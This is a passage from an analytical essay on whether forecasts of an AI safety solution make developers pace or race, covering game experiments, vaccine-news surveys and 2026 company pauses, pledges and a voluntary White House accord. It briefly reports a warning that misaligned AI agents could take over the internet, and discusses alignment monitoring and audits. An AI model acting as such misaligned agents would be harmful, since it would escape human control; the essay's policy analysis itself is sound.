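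It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 685 questions. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time. But it correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. The models in the table did not take this test, and larger models may well do better.

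The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. The researchers told some models to act as executives with one of six attitudes to risk. Switching from the most cautious attitude to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured appetite for risk, by contrast, had almost no relation to how they played.

This is a problem for using language models to study safety forecasts. A prompt announcing that safety will be solved in four rounds might change a model's choices because it sounds reassuring, even if the model can't work out what the date implies. Researchers would have to show that the models can follow the game before treating their choices as evidence about strategy.

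### Random and known endings

Experiments on cooperation have varied what players know about when a game will end. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had 390 students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where cooperating corresponds to pacing and defecting to racing. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. In the other half, everyone knew the number of rounds in advance.

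Dal Bó matched the average lengths, so the experiment changes the shape of the forecast while keeping its mean the same. A separate check found that students didn't overestimate how long the random games would last. After three games of practice with each rule, these shares of students cooperated in the first round:

| Expected number of rounds | Random ending | Known ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
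| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 31% | 13% |
| 4 | 46% | 35% |

Cooperation depended on both the expected length of the game and whether its ending was known or random. Replacing a known ending with a random one raised cooperation by 18 percentage points when the expected length was two rounds and by 12 points when it was four. Increasing the expected length from two rounds to four raised cooperation by 15 points with a random ending and by 21 points with a known one.

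The difference in cooperation between the two endings grew as the games went on. In the fourth round, 35 percent of students cooperated if the game might continue, but only 11 percent did if they knew that round was the last.

The theory of repeated games correctly predicts the direction of these results, but it predicts a larger effect than the experiments found. According to the theory, players who know when the game will end won't cooperate even in the first round, yet 35 percent of students began a four-round game by cooperating. Dal Bó also cites earlier experiments in which players knew the game would end after ten rounds, and cooperation started high and fell towards the end. A known end date may therefore do little harm to cooperation while it is still far away.

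Practice brought behaviour closer to the theory. In the games with a known ending, cooperation fell as students gained experience. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), each participant played between 23 and 77 games with random endings. Cooperation declined to low levels where the payoffs and the chance of another round were too low for it to be an equilibrium. AI companies won't get dozens of practice races, so beginners' behaviour may be the better guide.

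These results apply to a safety solution only if its arrival would end the companies' ability to punish each other. The students in Dal Bó's experiment also faced no risk of disaster and earned about $19 each, so it tests only the part of the theory about retaliation.

### Not knowing where the danger begins

In other experiments, a group has to contribute enough to avoid a disaster, sometimes without knowing how much is enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips, ten at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a certain threshold, each member lost €15.

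When the groups knew the threshold was 150 chips, 18 out of 20 avoided the disaster, including all ten that faced an uncertain loss of anywhere from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, all 20 groups failed.

The students could make non-binding pledges before they bought anything. When they knew the loss but not the threshold, they pledged about 16 chips each and bought fewer than eight. When they also knew the threshold, they pledged and bought about 15.

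In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied the width of the range while keeping its average at 150 chips. This is a mean-preserving spread, like those in the earlier comparisons of safety forecasts, but of an amount of effort instead of a date.

A simple calculation predicts when students should stop cooperating. An expensive chip costs a student €1 and returns 5 cents, for a net cost of 95 cents. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range 10 chips wide, one more chip within that range lowers the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to a student who would lose €15. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only 75 cents, which is less than its net cost. Students should stop buying when the range is wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

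The results from ten groups in each condition fit this prediction closely:

| Possible thresholds | Value of one more chip in lower risk | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | €15 for the last chip needed | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 | 18% |

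The six other groups in the second row each had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. Below that row, only one group had any chance, at 7 percent. The results for the known threshold and the widest range exactly match those from 2012, so the two papers may be reporting the same groups, and those rows shouldn't count as a replication.

Uncertainty about when a safety solution will arrive differs from uncertainty about a threshold. The students had to pay for all their chips before learning where the threshold was, and a wider range of possible thresholds made each chip less likely to be the one that reached it. Developers can see whether the solution has arrived, and can stop holding back when it does. Their restraint also doesn't have to reach a hidden total before it has any effect, because each month of pacing removes some risk.

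The two kinds of uncertainty become similar if developers have to fix the length of a joint pause in advance. If everybody knows that the solution will arrive in month 12, a 12-month pause is just long enough, and a pause one month shorter would fail. If the solution is equally likely to arrive at any time over the next 24 months, each extra month of pause raises the chance of success by only about four percentage points. The experiments suggest that support for a long enough pause could collapse under this uncertainty. An agreement to pause until the solution arrives would avoid this problem, but companies wouldn't know how long a pause they were agreeing to.

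*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold. AI developers also face an uncertain threshold, because nobody knows exactly how capable a system can become before current safety methods fail.

The students in these games knew the odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* describes other experiments in which participants didn't know the odds. Some found that groups do worse when the odds are unknown, while others found no significant effect. Forecasts of AI safety probably resemble the case with unknown odds, since experts disagree about the probabilities.

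### News of a rescue

Vaccine news provides the most direct test of how people behave when they expect a danger to end. Andersson and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,617 people in Sweden between 10 and 13 December 2020. Before answering questions about their plans, half read that some vaccines were more than 90 percent effective, that vaccination had begun in some countries, and that the EU was likely to approve a vaccine by the end of the month. The other half answered the same questions before reading the news.

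The people who had read the news planned to be less careful. Their average score on ten precautions, such as keeping their distance and isolating when ill, was 0.19 standard deviations lower. They were also four percentage points less willing to join a stay-at-home programme. These effects are modest, but they are the opposite of what Schnyder and colleagues predicted for a vaccine that is due soon.

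Andersson and colleagues think optimism is the likely reason. Good news may put people in a good mood, which makes risks seem smaller. It may also remind people of normal life and make them impatient to return to it. The people who had read the news were indeed more inclined to think life would start to look normal again by February, but their estimates of how long the pandemic would last were not significantly shorter.

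The news covered the vaccines' effectiveness as well as their timing, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of an earlier date. The people who read the news first also answered questions about the length of the pandemic before describing their plans, while the others described their plans first. Thinking about the end of the pandemic might have made people less careful even without any news.

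The survey also measured intentions. According to the working paper's title, the anticipation of vaccines reduces social distancing, but the journal version has the more cautious title *Anticipation of COVID-19 vaccines reduces willingness to socially distance* (2021). Intentions are still some evidence of behavior, since people's answers to such questions correlate strongly with actions such as buying a mask.

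Evidence from outside the survey is mixed. In *Good news for whom?*, Heap, Koop and colleagues studied how the announcement of the Pfizer vaccine's success on 9 November 2020 affected people's anxiety, beliefs, behaviour and opinions of the government in the United States and Britain. Most of these didn't change, though trust in politicians fell. The result may differ from the Swedish survey's partly because the announcement came a month earlier, when vaccination still seemed further away.

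In *The Great COVID-19 Vaccine Rollout*, Auld and Toxvaerd used Google's data on people's movements in 112 countries. Countries that vaccinated faster saw less distancing on some measures, and also fewer infections. But vaccinated people have a good reason to relax, so this study can't show how people behave while they wait for a vaccine.

None of these three studies found that people became more careful because a vaccine was coming. That doesn't refute the rational models, which describe what people would do if they understood their situation and cared only about the costs in the model. But the findings are a reason to doubt that an early safety forecast would make AI developers more careful just because caution had become more valuable to them. A company's board may analyse the risks more thoroughly than a member of the public answering a survey, but good news can make board members too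 optimistic as well.

### The missing experiment

An experiment on safety forecasts could start from the AI race game and make three changes:

- Each unsafe move carries a small chance, say 3 percent, of a disaster that leaves both players with nothing.
- A safety solution arrives in a round that a computer draws at random, and from then on unsafe moves carry no risk of disaster.
- The race continues after the solution arrives, for at least 20 rounds in total, so that players don't confuse the arrival of safety with the end of the competition.

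Each pair of players would see one of eight forecasts of when the solution will arrive:

| Shape of the forecast | Average of 4 rounds | Average of 8 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known date | Round 4 | Round 8 |
| Narrow spread | Round 3, 4 or 5, equally likely | Round 7, 8 or 9, equally likely |
| Two possible dates | Round 1 or 7, equally likely | Round 1 or 15, equally likely |
| Constant arrival rate | 25% chance each round | 12.5% chance each round |

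Comparing the columns would show the effect of the forecast's mean, and comparing the rows within a column would show the effect of its shape. The last two rows have similar spread but differ in what players learn by waiting. If no solution comes in round one, players with two possible dates know exactly when it will come, while those with a constant rate have learned nothing about how much longer it will take.

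The most useful result would be each player's choice in the first round. Later choices would also depend on what the rival had done and on whether the solution had already arrived, so they would be harder to compare across forecasts.

Further versions could test conditions where the theory predicts a different result. If the prize fell from 100 to 40 points once the solution arrived, an early forecast should encourage players to race, just as the owner of an oil field pumps faster when expecting a cheap substitute. If the game ended when the solution arrived, players should cooperate less when they know the date, as Dal Bó's students did. Giving some players the forecast as plain odds and others the same odds worded as good news could separate the effect of the date from the effect of optimism, which may explain the Swedish results.

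Language models could play every version first at little cost, provided a test showed they could follow the game. An experiment with people would need about 300 players per forecast, or 2,400 for all eight, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 46 and 35 percent in Dal Bó's four-round games. Paying them at the rates Fernández Domingos and Han offered, at most £7 a person, would cost less than £17,000.

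## What developers have forecast and what they did

AI companies are unlikely to volunteer for an experiment like this one. But they have publicly predicted how long safety work will take, and anyone can compare those predictions with what they did next.

### A four-year goal

OpenAI came closest to naming a date. In July 2023, it announced Superalignment, a research programme to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive before 2030. It promised the programme 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured, and put two senior researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in charge. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

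The announcement also defined success as convincing researchers in machine learning and safety that the problem was solved. OpenAI called its four-year goal very ambitious, didn't promise to reach it, and gave no probability of doing so.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months into the four-year plan, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised 20 percent. OpenAI continued some alignment research in other teams and kept releasing stronger models.

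The four years end in July 2027. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman still expected alignment and the difficulty of monitoring AI systems to limit progress in the near term, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

OpenAI had rivals and would probably have kept building stronger models whatever it believed about the date, so this history is weak evidence that it raced ahead because it expected a solution by 2027. The history is better evidence about the forecast, which depended on computing power that OpenAI controlled and, if Fortune's report is right, didn't provide.

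### Asking for time

By the summer of 2026, developers were asking for more time to make AI safe without saying when they would finish. In June, a co-founder of Anthropic wrote that making powerful AI safe could take time, and that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, was by then writing 80 percent of the company's code.

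In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. More than 1,100 people had signed by 28 July, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, and Fudenberg and Koh put the number at more than 1,300 in September. The signatories wrote that society may need to "buy time", but didn't estimate how much.

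The signatories also didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that this allowed people to sign even if they thought the time to act had not come. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how much the signatories disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. According to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted to slow the race and wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

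OpenAI replied that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Altman sounded more urgent in a podcast interview on the day the statement came out, shortly after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face cyberattacks. He said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society can adapt (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

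The AI Futures Project named a year for superintelligence but not for safety. Its essay *AI 2040: Plan A*, also from July, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown between the United States and China. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the essay, wanted development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look*. The year 2040 is part of a proposal to gain time, so it is not evidence that the group expects safety to be solved by then. The group also builds no frontier models, so it has no development to slow down.

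In an essay of September 2026, Amodei estimated what an extra year or two could achieve for AI safety, but he did not say when the work would be finished. He was more specific about the danger, warning that in six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

### What the companies did next

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and later said that this had a "real competitive cost". It had not announced a new estimate of how long solving safety would take. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that links the pause to a series of security incidents, and those incidents would have been reason enough to pause.

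Anthropic published figures on its own research in the week after Amodei's essay. About 6 percent of the computing power it used for research and development had recently gone to safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*, which cites the Washington Post. In Gan's scenario, safety gets about 9 percent of the computing power labs use for research, though Anthropic and Gan may define safety work differently.

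On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of the dozens who had moved earlier. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks is substantial when only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

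Six weeks is also 6 to 12 percent of the extra year or two that Amodei had said would be so valuable. If safety research were as productive as in Gan's scenario, six weeks of it would remove about 11 percent of the hazard of later systems, compared with 64 percent for a full year. The delay may remove less if other capability research continues during it, or more if the transferred staff speed up safety work.

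On another measure, Anthropic again does less alone than it recommends. It will wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* describes this as a sign of pressure from investors to keep up in the race.

Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began working with METR in October. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has provided the full access it promised, partly because each wants to protect its intellectual property.

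### An accord without a speed limit

Governments were less enthusiastic about slowing down. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

On 29 September, Trump nevertheless presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

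The accord is one page long and asks each company for four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives the reports.

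Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no penalties and lets each company decide how much computing power to use for capability research. Each company gains as much as before by speeding up. The audits could still reduce the risk by getting companies to put more effort into safety.

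Gan's conclusion is convincing for the accord as signed. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, so audits might help if they revealed each company's progress to its rivals. Under the accord, however, the audit reports go to a company's own board. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might eventually include a speed limit and might become law, but so far the accord gives a company no new reason to expect its rivals to slow down.

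### Conditions instead of dates

Some proposals set a condition instead of a date. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

Like the open-ended pause considered earlier, the prohibition would have no fixed length, and it would be permanent if scientists never agreed. A company that expected agreement within three years would give up much less by supporting it than one that expected agreement to take thirty.

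OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared standards that would limit how far superintelligence could exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the limits would rise as confidence in safety methods grew. OpenAI argues that shared standards would stop careful companies from falling behind, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

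To determine when a company has reached a threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements in reasoning. InfoCom notes that outsiders can't check OpenAI's published scores because they come from the company's internal code.

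A company can also change a condition before having to meet it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety standards by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but had not published the full definition it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had revised the system in October 2024, and that its current policy included capability thresholds for the fourth level. The current policy left out the more detailed warning signs that the original promise covered.

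### Do these statements amount to a forecast?

To use a statement in the models described earlier, we would need the probability of a solution by various dates. The main statements give much less than that:

| Statement | Time mentioned | Condition or goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Superalignment, July 2023 | Four years | Researchers accept that the core technical problems are solved |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | None | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
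| *AI 2040: Plan A*, July 2026 | Superintelligence delayed until 2040 | More time to prepare and solve safety problems |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | None | Tools that would make pacing possible |
| Amodei, September 2026 | An extra year or two | A large but unspecified reduction in risk |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | None | Adequate safeguards at each capability threshold |

OpenAI's four-year goal is compatible with very different forecasts. If the time to a solution is exponentially distributed, a 90 percent chance of success within four years implies a mean wait of about 1.7 years, while a 10 percent chance implies a mean of about 38 years. A company might reasonably announce the same ambitious goal in either case.

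*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Of those who answered a question about the alignment problem, 57 percent thought it was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. Only 20 percent of respondents to another question thought it more likely than not that users of AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices.

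The question about 2028 has a date and is fairly clear, but it is about understanding a system's reasons, which is only part of making the system safe. The answers about difficulty include no date. So neither result provides a median date for a safety solution or a range around it.

A better survey would first define "solved", which might mean having a method that a named panel judges will keep every system up to a stated capability under human control. Respondents could then give the dates by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of success, and the chance that it would never happen. They would also need to say how fast they expected AI capabilities to advance, because a company can't use a date that assumes a two-year slowdown to predict what will happen if everyone races.

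### Why the order of events proves little

Even good forecasts would not show by themselves how forecasts affect caution, because a company may decide on its plans first and then choose a forecast that justifies them. A company that wants to release a model soon can emphasise how quickly safety research is advancing, while one that wants rules that apply to its rivals can emphasise how much work remains. The forecast would then match the plan without having influenced it.

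Forecasts of safety and capability also tend to move together, because AI that speeds up research can speed up both. Suppose a company expects a safety solution in three years on average and a rival's success in five, with both times exponentially distributed. The solution then has a 62.5 percent chance of coming first. If AI halves both expected times, the chance stays at 62.5 percent. If it halves only the time to a safety solution, the chance rises to 77 percent. An outsider who knew only that the safety solution was now expected in 18 months couldn't tell whether the rival had become any less likely to succeed first if the company waited.

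Several possible causes of caution coincided in 2026, and there is no comparison group because no similar company faced all of them with a different safety forecast.

Private forecasts would be more useful than public ones. If a company's researchers recorded when they expected AI safety to be solved every few months, before managers decided on the next training run, outsiders could later check whether changes in the forecasts came before changes in the plans. Evaluators working inside the companies could collect these records. The records would still be weaker evidence than an experiment, but managers would find it harder to adjust a forecast to fit a decision they had already made.

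### Sincere or strategic?

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic called for slower development while it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that holds every company in place would preserve the leader's advantage. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established companies. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Elon Musk backed Amodei's call, though xAI, where Musk is chief executive, had raised $20 billion to speed up its own AI development.

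A reputation for safety can also be good for business. Amodei says many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Anthropic's shares rose about 10 percent on the day it announced the six-week delay, though one day's price can't show what investors thought of the delay.

However, the companies did make some sacrifices. OpenAI stopped training its best models for a time, and Anthropic gave up six weeks in a close race. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that two Anthropic researchers, Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton, had recently left and warned that companies were racing to build superintelligence. Benton also thought the companies were underinvesting in safety. People who give up a job at a leading AI company have less to gain from marketing it,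 so their warnings are better evidence of sincere concern than a chief executive's essay, though they don't show what the chief executive believes.

A company can sincerely want a joint slowdown and still keep racing. Company A or B in the opening example would ask for a slowdown and race until it got one, because slowing down alone would leave it worse off. Anthropic's 14-day wait fits this pattern, since Amodei recommends a much longer wait as a rule for all developers. But a company that wanted only to protect its lead might behave the same way.

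A company's policy proposals are better evidence of its motives when they would hurt the company. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants regulators to be able to block a company's internal training runs as well as its releases, and he opposes using federal law to stop states from adopting stricter rules. These positions are hard to explain only as attempts to protect Anthropic, although a large company can afford to comply with strict rules more easily than a small one.

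Anthropic will face a more revealing choice in January, when it must either start training or extend the delay. Amodei has promised to extend it if the company's progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory. An extension would set the company back, especially if rivals were about to release stronger models. If Anthropic starts training on schedule, outsiders will need to know what standard it set beforehand to judge whether safety work had caught up or the company had decided not to wait any longer.
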